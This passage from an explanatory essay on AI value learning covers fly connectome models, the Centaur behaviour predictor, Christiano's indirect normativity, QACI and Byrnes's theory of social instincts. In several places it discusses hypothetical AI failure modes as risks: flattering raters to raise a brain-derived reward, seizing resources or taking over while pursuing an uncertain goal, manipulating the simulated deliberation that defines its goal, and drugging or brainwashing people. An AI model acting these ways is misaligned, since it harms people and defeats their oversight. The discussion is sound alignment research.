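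Eon's fly is not an emulation in the sense that Sandberg and Bostrom intended. It doesn't learn or get hungry, and it controls its legs quite differently from a real fly. Eon Systems acknowledges these limits and calls the project a research and demonstration platform. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that it is not a full copy of a fly and prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

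A second wave of demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome. Hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing Beat Saber, Doom and Minecraft, and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of the demonstrations do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had overlearned one song and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it performed. In those cases, as with the sphinx, the training could explain the skill regardless of the original wiring.

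The new connectome may still lead to better models, because it includes the nerve cord, through which a fly's brain controls its legs. A model that used the nerve cord's real wiring would rely less on a trained add-on.

### Switching neurons on and off

Perturbation experiments can distinguish between models that recordings can't. In the chain of three neurons, adding 10 to B raises C to 200 in one model and 150 in the other, so researchers could tell them apart without recording B. Perturbation can also help show whether one neuron drives another. If two neurons always fire together in recordings, one may drive the other, or an unrecorded third neuron may drive both. If researchers activate the first neuron at random times and the second still follows, a third neuron driving both can't explain the result.

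*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a systematic way to map how strongly each neuron affects the others. This map, the effectome, would complement the connectome, which shows only which neurons connect. The proposed method uses the wiring to decide where to look and perturbations to measure the effects, and its estimates are sound even when unrecorded neurons interfere. The paper's analysis of the connectome also suggests that much of the fly's brain activity takes place in small groups of neurons, with little effect of one group on another. If experiments confirm this, researchers could build the map piece by piece. They would need some such shortcut, because a brain with 127,400 neurons has about 8 billion pairs.

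Almost none of this is possible in people. Optogenetics, like calcium imaging, requires genetic modification, which researchers can't justify in a healthy volunteer. Electrodes can't single out one type of cell, and surgeons implant them only where a patient needs them. Magnetic stimulation through the skull is safe enough for volunteers, but it acts on patches of the brain's surface a centimetre or more across and hardly reaches the hypothalamus. Drugs act almost everywhere in the brain at once. The experiments most useful for value learning are also the hardest to defend, because they would have to change what somebody wants.

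An accurate emulation would avoid these limits, because researchers could alter any neuron in it as often as they liked. But they may need perturbation data to build an accurate emulation. Jonas and Kording already had this kind of unlimited access to their chip.

### Predicting people without explaining them

Some researchers have trained large models to predict people's behaviour directly, without using wiring data. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an open language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur then predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. It still did well when the researchers gave the two-step task a new cover story. The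 further training also made the model's internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans, although the training data included no scans.

Critics doubt that Centaur does this the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option, but Centaur often still gave the original participants' answers. It had apparently learned patterns in the records that it could use without understanding the task. Its predictions can still be right for experiments like those it trained on, but both results suggest that it could fail without warning on other kinds.

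Centaur is also limited as a source for learning values because it approximates a policy, and even a perfect record of someone's policy doesn't separate their goals from their mistakes. It can still help researchers look for that separation. Binz and colleagues searched for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple theory of decision-making did not, then used them to improve the theory. Researchers can use an accurate predictor to see how much of people's behaviour follows some pattern, and so how much a good explanation should cover.

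Other models predict neural activity instead of choices. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a "digital twin" of mouse visual cortex, a network trained on recordings of mice watching films. It could predict how neurons would respond to kinds of images it had not been trained on, and it could adapt to a new mouse after relatively little recording. Researchers can test thousands of images on the twin and then check the most interesting ones in a live animal. But the twin's internal connections needn't correspond to synapses, so altering one is not equivalent to perturbing the mouse's brain. The experimenters also control the input by choosing the film, whereas no comparable record exists of everything that leads to a moral decision.

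Combining wiring and recordings may help. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* mentions networks that start from the measured wiring and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without those constraints. Starting from measured wiring gives researchers more to check, though better performance doesn't show that the networks decide as mice do.

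### Training AI on brain recordings

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training general AI models on human brain data as well as text. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so a person's brain activity contains more information than their observable actions. Donoso hopes that the part of this activity that scanners can capture also contains something useful that the actions leave out. Brain data is scarce and expensive, so Donoso would save it for the most valuable steps in training. One suggested method, "reinforcement learning from human brain", would supplement people's ratings of AI models' answers, which Donoso thinks capture only part of how people value things.

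The proposal is theoretical, but brain recordings could add information that ratings lack. Suppose a woman rates one AI answer above another. Her rating looks the same whether she strongly preferred that answer, could hardly choose or had stopped paying attention. A recording might help distinguish these cases, and an AI could then give less weight to careless ratings. This would require only a reliable correlation between recordings and these mental states, not a theory of how her brain reaches a judgement.

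Using her brain's value signal as the reward itself would be much riskier, even if researchers corrected for how it rescales with context. The signal would respond to whatever pleases her at the time. An AI trained to raise it might learn to flatter her, and researchers couldn't detect this from the signal, because flattery would raise it too.

A model that predicts a person's choices without capturing how their brain makes them is most useful where someone can check its predictions. It could predict what the person would object to and stop an AI before it does something they would hate, and in familiar situations the person could correct its mistakes. It is least trustworthy for choices unlike any the person has made, because there is no record to compare its predictions with. A model with the right mechanism should do better on those choices, but so far researchers have come close to one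 only in circuits like the fly's, where they could test the model by switching neurons on and off.

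## Could an emulated person's judgement define an AI's goal?

One proposal would define an AI's goal as doing whatever a particular person would recommend after centuries of thought. This would mean predicting choices unlike any that a real person has ever made, but nobody would need to know how that person's brain reaches its conclusions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked the idea out in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He gave his motive in a short forum post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*. He thought humanity was under threat of catastrophe and should leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone under less time pressure.

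### How the definition works

Suppose the designers choose the nurse who discovered her friend's mistake. They collect a large amount of data about her, such as brain scans or her replies to messages on a computer. They then define H as the shortest program that reproduces all of the data. Nobody has to find this program, because the definition only has to determine which program it is.

Next, the designers define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. Such a machine is fairly easy to define because its complete mathematical description is short. They describe a setting in which H works at a terminal connected to T for as long as she likes. Her instructions are to write a utility function, and the AI's goal, U, is to maximize that function.

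In Christiano's version, the emulated person writes a program that takes no input and returns a single number between 0 and 1. An AI can still affect the number, because the program can be about the AI. With unlimited computing power, the program could simulate possible universes until it found one containing the AI, check what the AI did there, and return 0.9 if people were flourishing and 0.1 if they were miserable. The real AI would know that the simulated AI makes the same choice it does, so it could raise the number by treating people well. One commenter doubted that a program cut off from the world could describe the world well enough, and thought any solution had to include observing it.

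The nurse could also leave U undefined by accident, by starting a program that never finishes. A limit of a million years per program would prevent this, but she might eventually need programs that run for longer than any fixed limit. A commenter suggested giving T an instruction that determines whether a program will ever finish. No real computer can do this for every program, but T is imaginary, so the definition could include it. However, this would make U even harder to reason about.

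### Following a goal without computing it

One critic compared the plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon where people could work on the problem. Another commenter replied that the AI would only have to reason about the probable outcome of the nurse's deliberation, not run it.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog essay, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The definition fixes that number exactly, although nobody could ever count that high. Mathematicians can still estimate it with the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ whole numbers below the limit is prime.

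The AI would likewise treat U as an unknown quantity that it can have beliefs about. Suppose it is considering whether to cure a disease. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the nurse's function would score this at 0.9 and a 5% chance that it would score it at 0.2, so the expected value is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. Drugging everyone into contentment might have a 10% chance of scoring 0.9 and a 90% chance of scoring 0.1, for an expected value of 0.18. The AI would cure the disease without having simulated the nurse at all.

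We can predict that the nurse would condemn torture, and Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as we are could predict it too. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* challenged this hope with an example from cryptography. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a file but practically impossible to turn back into the file. Suppose the designers replace the nurse's data with its hash, and define H by searching all possible files for the one that matches. The definition still refers to the nurse, and we can still predict that she would condemn torture because we know whose data was hashed. But an AI that had only the definition couldn't predict this without reversing the hash.

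Christiano replied that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter answered that it would first need a usable model of a human, and that nobody knew how to define "torture" formally enough to discuss it. This objection has weakened since 2012, because language models can easily predict a nurse's opinion of torture. The designers would still have to get an AI to connect this knowledge to U. Its predictions would also be much less reliable on the questions for which she needs centuries of thought, because that thought might change her mind.

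An AI might also decide that its estimates of U weren't good enough and seize vast resources to improve them. Until it knew what the nurse valued, its goal would give it no reason to spare anyone in the process. One reply was that if an AI could see that taking over the world would serve U, it could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That may be true, but it assumes the AI learns enough about her values before it can do serious damage.

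### Why no theory of the brain is needed

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of a person's policy isn't enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make. Christiano's proposal needs only the policy, which here means what the nurse would type next given everything on her screen. She separates her wants from her mistakes herself when she reflects and decides that some of her past choices were wrong.

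Christiano also doubts that people have a fixed utility function. Their preferences change over time, depend on the available options and conflict with one another. A committee that is still arguing has no single set of preferences either, but one can ask what it would agree on after a long discussion. In the comments on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, one reader liked Christiano's design for the related reason that it assumes less about what morality is than Ku's theory does.

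Predictions of behaviour are easier to check than inferred values. Researchers could show the nurse a new message and see whether H gives the same reply. But they could test H only in situations they could put her in, and they couldn't make her think for 500 years.

### The simplest model may not be the person

The definition selects the shortest program that reproduces the data, which may not be a model of the nurse. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described this problem. If the universe is deterministic and its laws are simple, the shortest program may be a description of the whole universe plus directions for finding the nurse in it. The laws and directions might take a few thousand bits (a made-up figure), while a list of one brain's connections takes several quadrillion. Such a program would reproduce everything she did, but it contains only one history,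 in which she never sat down at an unlimited computer. Its response to a new message would therefore depend on some arbitrary rule for inserting the message into that history.

The shortest program might also describe a universe in which a far more powerful agent is simulating the nurse. That agent could match all the recorded data and then make her recommend whatever it wanted. The same danger arises in Kosoy's proposal when an AI searches for its makers. Christiano thought different measures of complexity might fix some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

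He is less worried about small errors in the model. A slightly wrong model of a brain soon makes wrong predictions, so the data would rule it out. This is a good answer to accidental errors, but the data wouldn't rule out an agent that gave the right replies until the recordings ended.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every choice about what to model is also a moral choice. Its writer is less charitable when hungry, which seems a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but people care about the hungry partly because they know what hunger is like. Christiano's rule partly takes this choice away from the designers, because it picks the model by simplicity, but they would still have to choose what to record. If they recorded the nurse only after meals, the data would contain little evidence of how she thinks when hungry.

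### Could the AI influence the deliberation?

The easiest way for the AI to get a high score might be to get the nurse to write a function that is easy to satisfy. It can't send her a message, since she is imaginary. But if she simulates the AI to find out how it would behave, its behaviour affects what she sees, and perhaps what she writes. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* at first considered this a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

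Another commenter replied that the AI should affect only the value of the finished function, not the people writing it. The imagined setting would take no input from outside, and the nurse would avoid running the AI there as she would any other dangerous program. The first commenter accepted this. But Christiano expected the people inside to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because studying it would help them control it. The protection would then last only until the nurse judged she no longer needed it, and she could be wrong.

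The arrangement also resembles a trade. The nurse cares about our world but can change only a number, which is all the AI cares about. If all goes well, the AI uses its power over our world to make it a good one and gets a high score in return. But a commenter pointed out that if human values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to serve them instead of us. The nurse would also realise that her situation was hypothetical as soon as she saw an apparently unlimited computer. Christiano admitted that this discovery would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter.

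### Centuries alone

One commenter suggested that an emulated person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. The commenter saw no easy remedy, because entertainment might distract the person or change their values, and planning to end the simulation once they had answered would make them think about their own death.

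Christiano replied that the nurse would have unlimited computing power, so she could start by making herself a very pleasant place to work. She could then create colleagues by copying herself, emulating other people, or simulating worlds like Earth and taking people from them. Critics answered that this makes her first task much harder than moral philosophy. She would have to found a society, keep it productive and prevent everyone's values from drifting, starting with her own. They added that small early choices could have large effects later, and that she might create an attractive companion and never work on the question.

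Even a small risk adds up over such a long time. If she had a 1% chance each year of lasting corruption of her values, she would have a 37% chance of getting through a century with her values intact and less than a 1% chance of getting through five centuries. Colleagues could catch some of these changes, but not the ones they all shared.

### QACI

A later variant, Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI, pronounced "quashy"), replaces the centuries with many short periods of ordinary life. It began as an alternative to PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for inferring the goals of an AI's makers. Leake thought it hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the part of a person's mind whose goals we would want. Leake and Persson later set out QACI's mathematics for Orthogonal, a research group, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

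Suppose that on Monday a computer saves a file of a million random bits, the "question", on the nurse's laptop, and on Friday she saves a file of her own, the "answer". The random file is almost certain to be unique, so the two files together identify one person and one week. The AI then works out what she would have saved on Friday if the Monday file had been a real question, such as "What should the AI's goal be?"

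In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a "carver" function splits a world into a piece of data q and everything else, r. In simplified notation, the answer to a new question q′ is

A(q′) = read(run(put(q′, r)))

where "put" places the new question in the world where the old one was, "run" lets events unfold until Friday, and "read" extracts the answer file.

The AI can't tamper with the real week, because that week is already over. The nurse also spends the imagined week at home with her books and friends, so she is much less likely to break down than someone alone for centuries. *The QACI alignment plan* presents the method as a possible way to carry out coherent extrapolated volition or a long reflection, an extended period in which people work out what to do with the future. Designers could make each week's answer the next week's question, so 52 questions would give a year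 of work without anyone living through more than a week of it. But each week would begin with the nurse as she was on the same Monday, plus notes from any earlier weeks. This limits drift, but it also prevents the slow changes of heart a person might need.

QACI also has difficulty finding the right person, because there may be many ways to locate the files in a world. If the laptop backs up the Monday file to a server, the AI might locate the backup instead of the original. It would then put its question on the server, where the nurse would never see it, and get her old answer back. Leake expects most ways of locating the files to produce garbage when the AI applies them to other worlds, but hopes that the working ones will outweigh the noise. Aliens somewhere in a large enough universe could also be faking the whole week, and the AI might then consult them instead of the nurse.

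### Whose judgement?

Commenters on *Formalizing value extrapolation* questioned whether any reasonably intelligent person would do. One thought that a village fool would fail and asked how anyone could know that an ordinary person was above the threshold. Another asked what would happen if the AI simulated Hitler. The nurse could create wiser advisers to help her, but she would have to recognise wisdom and want to follow it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad question whether human preferences are the right target at all, and mention sociopaths and sadists as one reason for doubt.

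The choice would matter less if thoughtful people all eventually reached the same conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the best utility function to a beacon visible from any of the lower hills around it. It considers such convergence possible but too uncertain to bet the future on, and warns that a powerful AI could turn a small error into a large one. For example, if the nurse's function were right about everything except the value of variety, the AI might fill the future with copies of one excellent afternoon.

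According to the essay, coherent extrapolated volition is preferable because it draws on many people. Christiano's nurse could also consult everyone, by emulating or reconstructing them. But she would decide whom to include and how to settle their disagreements, so her values would still have more influence than anyone else's.

### Running real emulations

Designers could run emulations of people they trust instead of asking an AI to predict an imaginary deliberation. They could talk to the emulations, look for signs of strain, compare copies that had worked separately and stop if something seemed wrong. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. But scientists are far from scanning a human brain in enough detail. Fudan University's human-scale simulation also runs so slowly that, at its speed, a year of thought would take 120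 years.

Emulated people could also do more than advise. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) points out that with abundant computing power they could multiply extremely quickly, work faster than humans and create successors more capable than themselves. He would therefore find it reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or the human population. Even if everyone on a nurse's ward trusts her, her record there doesn't show how she would act if she could make a million copies of herself.

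One plan from the 2012 discussion combines the two approaches. An AI would run a team of emulated researchers for a fixed number of steps, then hand control of the world to whatever program they had written. Until the handover, the AI would have no human values to guide it, and the plan's proposer accepted that the AI might destroy the outside world before then.

### Could the emulations suffer?

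If an emulation begged to stop, the processes behind its plea would correspond to the ones that make a person beg. It would be reckless to run the nurse for centuries on the assumption that only biological brains can feel. A reader of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* complained that people worried about AI risk tend to ignore the possibility that AIs will be conscious. That possibility is harder to ignore with an emulation, because the designers would choose it for its similarity to a person.

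The nurse might agree to a scan, but the copy would experience the consequences. If the designers ran 1,000 copies for a week each and then deleted them, they might be ending 1,000 lives. Saving the copies instead and letting them stop work whenever they wished would reduce the harm. Letting them stop might also produce better answers than forcing tired or frightened copies to continue.

Christiano's proposal may only partly avoid the problem. Nobody has to run H, and an AI can predict that a kind person would condemn torture without creating that person. But the more exactly it tries to predict her conclusions, the closer its calculations may come to an emulation of her, and it might run a great many of them. Nobody knows how detailed a prediction can be before it feels anything, so designers can't tell how accurate they can make it without risking harm to a conscious being.

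The same problem arises inside the imagined setting, where the nurse might have to simulate whole histories of Earth, including all their suffering, to find our world. One commenter argued that no moral person would do this. Even if what happens in a calculation that is never run doesn't matter to us, it would matter to her, and because the proposal relies on her conscience, we can't assume she would ignore it.

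### What Christiano thought of it

Christiano never recommended building an AI with this goal. In 2012 he wrote, "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out", but he thought a precise definition would let people state their objections precisely. He later described the goal as an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

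Christiano then moved to other approaches. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the proposal alongside a newer Christiano proposal that avoids learning values altogether. He has remained interested in leaving hard questions for later. In *Indirect decision theory*, he says he is not yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) to an AI.

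About ten years after the original post, he proposed a new definition and gave two reasons for the change. An AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about something so abstract, and imaginary people in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In the new version, the AI predicts what real people would say about their own futures while it protects them. The nurse could leave a decision to the person she will be tomorrow, who could leave it to the person she will be the day after, so each step involves a fairly ordinary person in a fairly ordinary world.

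This version has a different weakness. Suppose the nurse at the end of the chain realises that things went wrong years earlier. If she says so, the AI will choose a different future and she will never exist, so she might claim to be satisfied. Christiano acknowledged the problem and said it wasn't clear how to handle it.

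## Could the drives behind human kindness be built into an AI?

Christiano's proposals all rely on the judgement of particular people. Steven Byrnes would instead copy the innate drives that lead people to care about one another, and let an AI develop its own values from them. He has in mind a "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI that learns and plans the way the human cortex does and can do whatever people can. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* explains that such an AI would need a reward function and that its programmers could put anything they liked in it. If they chose badly, the AI would not care whether people lived or died.

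Byrnes has spent years trying to work out the part of the human reward function that leads to kindness. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), revised in May, contains his current answer.

### Why a friend's pain is hard to detect

The genome can build a circuit that reacts to bitter food, because the same kinds of nerve cell carry that signal in everyone. It can't build a circuit for "my friend is in pain" in the same way. In Byrnes's view, the cortex learns nearly all its concepts from experience, so the neurons that represent a particular friend differ from one brain to the next and nothing marks them as special. The innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem still have to react to those neurons, and Byrnes calls the problem of how they do so a symbol grounding problem.

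*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of the introduction, gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. You need to know about grammar, politics and Rita to understand the insult, but it stings at once, and the circuit that makes it sting contains none of that knowledge.

Learning requires a signal that shows when a guess was right, and nothing in your body measures what Rita thinks of you. So it isn't enough to say that the brain learns the connection.

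Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would reject the problem. They think the cortex has innate modules for social life, and the genome might connect those modules directly to the drives. Byrnes accepts that his problem depends on the cortex learning from scratch. But no genome contains a concept of Rita, so even a brain with innate modules would need some way to connect particular people to its drives.

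### A scalded hand

Suppose the nurse is eating lunch when her friend comes in clutching a hand she has just scalded. In Byrnes's account, the nurse's brain gets from this sight to a feeling of sympathy in five steps.

**An innate detector notices a person.** Areas of the brainstem such as the superior colliculus respond to rough cues, including faces, voices and ways of moving. They can make mistakes, just as a spider detector might also respond to a centipede. Detecting a person triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which lasts a fraction of a second.

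**A thought assessor predicts a feeling.** Thought assessors are groups of neurons that learn to predict innate reactions from what the cortex is currently thinking. Byrnes places many of them in and around the amygdala. They explain why someone who recoils from spiders also tenses up on hearing that there is one behind her. A simple version makes the prediction

p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is how active concept i is and wᵢ is the weight the assessor gives it. The assessor then compares p with the actual innate signal s and adjusts each weight by

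Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Like the dopamine models, this rule learns from prediction errors, but here the prediction is about one bodily reaction.

The nurse has burned herself before. Each time, her concept of a burn and her innate distress signal were both fully active (x = 1 and s = 1), so the weight on "burn" rose to about 1. Thinking about her friend's burn uses some of the same neurons as thinking about her own. If this activates the concept at 0.4, her distress assessor outputs 0.4. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is faster and fainter than what people usually mean by empathy, and it isn't kind in itself, since a bully's brain would do the same.

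**The brain stops the assessor from correcting itself.** The friend's burn doesn't hurt the nurse, so her own distress signal is 0 when the assessor predicts 0.4. An assessor that learned from this error could give the concept "someone else" a weight of −0.4. It would then predict 1 for her own burns and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for her friend's. Both predictions would be correct, but she would have no sympathy left.

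Byrnes therefore proposes that certain assessors learn only while a person is paying attention to their own bodily sensations. The social attention reflex briefly turns the nurse's attention away from those sensations, so the weight on "someone else" stays at zero and the output at 0.4.

Goslings may have a simpler version of this switch. They learn to follow whatever roughly mother-like object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, even if it is a boot. Byrnes suggests that an innate detector trains an assessor during those hours and that the assessor then permanently stops learning.

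**The reflex labels the feeling as someone else's.** An output of 0.4 would normally mean the nurse was about to be in mild pain herself. While the reflex is active, a gate opens and the steering subsystem treats the same output as a sign that another person is in pain. It needs no information about kettles, hands or friends to do this. By the same reasoning, innate social reactions can respond only to what others seem to feel. If the friend were looking at a saxophone, the nurse might realise this, but her hypothalamus couldn't use that information.

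**The steering subsystem turns the feeling into a reward.** Byrnes describes this step in words and diagrams, but a simple formula captures most of it:

R = a × f × v

Here v is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. The jolt of arousal the person causes is a, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. With v = −0.4, f = 0.5 and a = 1, the nurse gets a reward of −0.2, and she can relieve this discomfort by helping. If she hated this colleague and f were −0.5, the reward would be +0.2 and she would enjoy seeing the colleague feel bad.

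### Does empathy come free?

Beren Millidge, a researcher who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, disagrees about the third step. He argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism. In his account, a brain has to estimate how rewarding a new situation will be from its similarity to old ones. "She is in pain" is similar to "I am in pain", so some of the bad feeling should carry over. Evolution might then have strengthened this effect, or restricted it to exclude rivals.

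Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains are good at telling similar things apart. Tofu and feta look alike, but an adult who loves one and hates the other doesn't confuse them. A child who likes tofu might expect to like feta, but only until the first bite. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy watching someone else get one, then learn that watching doesn't feel like anything.

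One commenter suggested that the environment could prevent this unlearning, because a young child does better when the people around it are well. Byrnes doubted that the lesson would last. He gave the example that nobody let him drive as a child, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough.

The scalded-hand calculation supports Byrnes if people keep learning while they watch others. In that case, something must protect sympathy from being corrected by learning, though it may not be the mechanism Byrnes proposes. Millidge's response to Byrnes also appealed to an extra mechanism, so they may disagree more about how much such a mechanism has to do than about whether one exists.

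### One circuit, four rewards

*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output according to whether the other person seems to be a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

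The desire for approval doesn't need a separate circuit. A friend who is talking to you may trigger the social attention reflex once a second or more, and at those moments their feelings are usually about you, so you learn to seek whatever makes them feel good while they are thinking about you.

*Social drives 2* (2025) attributes much of human behaviour to this reward, including helpfulness, following norms, and pride. Assessors also respond to imagined scenes, so people can reward themselves by picturing how they look to someone they admire. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. This response to imagined scenes may also help explain why people follow norms when nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a box with a spider inside can feel some unease despite knowing the box is sealed. But the same reward also encourages flattery, hiding mistakes,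 and taking credit for other people's work.

People with a lot of sympathy don't always have a strong desire for approval, as one might expect if one circuit produces both. Byrnes answers that people differ in what triggers the reflex. Someone who hardly reacts to a person across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would learn to seek approval more than to relieve suffering. That could be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any mixture of the two traits would fit some pattern of triggers.

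### Which links have evidence behind them

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Innate detectors for one's own species | Strong: nearly all animals treat their own kind differently |
| Cells in the steering subsystem that control social behaviour | Strong in rodents, indirect in people |
| Assessors that learn to predict innate reactions | Fair: research on the amygdala supports the general idea |
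| Learning that stops when attention leaves one's own body | Conjecture |
| A reflex that labels a feeling as someone else's | Conjecture, with no identified cells |
| A setting for friend or enemy | Conjecture, with no identified cells |
| A single circuit behind both sympathy and approval | Conjecture |

Byrnes's own confidence falls in roughly this order. He calls his specific account of compassion speculative and "oversimplified at best".

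Experiments show that rats help one another selectively, but don't identify the mechanism. Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats free a trapped rat only when they feel friendly towards it, and Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits a companion. Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain both results. For example, a contented rat might make a squeak that other rats innately like to hear.

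*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) defends the hypothesis that concern for someone in need makes people want to help that person, not just feel better themselves. *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* (Fiske, 2009) holds that people must see someone as human, with a mind, before they can empathise. This fits the idea that sympathy begins with detecting a person, but neither claim establishes what the hypothalamus does.

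USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness had coincided with rewards for themselves, and went on caring after the rewards stopped. Byrnes could say that good experiences had moved that person towards the "friend" end of the scale. Millidge could equally say that ordinary learning had created a concern that lasted without further reward.

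Some readers of *Social drives 1* find the friend-or-enemy setting too simple. One asked why people feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier, or admire a rival they dislike. Replying to a similar question, Byrnes suggested that someone can seem like a friend when you attend to one thing about them and an enemy when you attend to another, and that people switch between the two very quickly. This fits the example of the soldier, who is both an opponent and a man in pain, but nobody can check it without recordings from the proposed cells.

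### Copying the source of values

*Two paths forward*, another chapter of Byrnes's introduction, contrasts two ways to align a brain-like AGI. Designers could decide what it should want and try to make it want that, as in coherent extrapolated volition and most other value learning. Or they could give it social instincts based on human ones and let its goals develop from them. They would then trust it because they understood how its goals had formed, without knowing exactly what those goals were.

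The two approaches fail differently. An AI that had learned the content of the nurse's values could describe precisely what she wants for her friend and her patients, but it would act on this only if its designers had also made it want to. An AI with her drives would find her distress unpleasant in itself, but it might badly misjudge what would help. It would also form its own attachments, which might not match hers.

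Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) sketches how programmers might build the second kind. They would first have the AI watch a lot of video of people so that it formed concepts of human emotions. Then they would find those concepts inside the AI and label them, which would replace the brain's learning switch. Ordinary software for recognising faces and speech would replace the brainstem's detectors. The AI could develop sympathy by watching people, but approval requires someone who can react to it, so it would also have to talk with live people. The programmers could decide whose approval counted.

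They could also leave out spite by fixing f above zero. But in Byrnes's theory, a brain recognises feelings in others by using its own as a model, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to notice it in people. He thinks the AI might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

Neither of the remaining rewards is safe alone. A powerful AI with only the sympathy reward might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin, because it would pursue their pleasure rather than what they choose. An AI with only the approval reward might flatter people, or brainwash them into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that pride in being honest and helpful would restrain the pursuit of pleasure. If very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would have no effect, some strength in between should work, but he doesn't know what it is.

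Byrnes would try to build an AI that takes pride in honesty by making it dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. People who love wine often become proud of knowing about wine and want to share it, and he thinks a love of understanding could similarly turn into pride in telling the truth. An AI that only wanted a particular person's approval would be more likely to learn to seem honest, because seeming honest earns approval. His current favourite plan is to have a truth-loving AI think about the dangers of advanced AI and discuss the options with people. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he considers the alternatives worse.

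The labels create another problem. If the AI keeps learning from them as the world changes, it will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. For instance, a face detector can't tell a person from a perfect animation of one. But if the AI stops learning from the labels, its concepts will keep changing while its old reactions stay fixed, and those reactions may become attached to the wrong things. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and has no solution yet.

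### People with these drives do terrible things

Nearly every slave owner and war criminal had some version of these drives, and Byrnes's theory partly explains why the drives didn't stop them. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to notice, so sympathy rewards people for relieving it but also for looking away. They can decide that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter, is doing fine or isn't a person. An AI could do the same. It could also extend sympathy too far and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

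Byrnes replies that at least a few people turn out wise and kind, which shows that human drives can lead to good values, and that designers could remove some of the drives that lead to bad ones. He also argues that if people can reach a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes says his biggest worry about building human social instincts into an AI is that they may have good effects only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power. When he is tempted to lie, for example, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI clever enough never to get caught might not have that deterrent. But he noticed that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that he readily annoys people by disagreeing with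 them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive without any risk of exposure, though only in a mind that developed in the right way. His evidence is mostly introspection, and he has never held absolute power.

A partial copy of the drives would add to the uncertainty. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. If they copied only that part, they could not argue that the AI is safe because people with the same drives are safe. They would need a detailed theory of how each drive combines with experience, and Byrnes describes that theory as a textbook nobody has written.

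### Would a good upbringing help?

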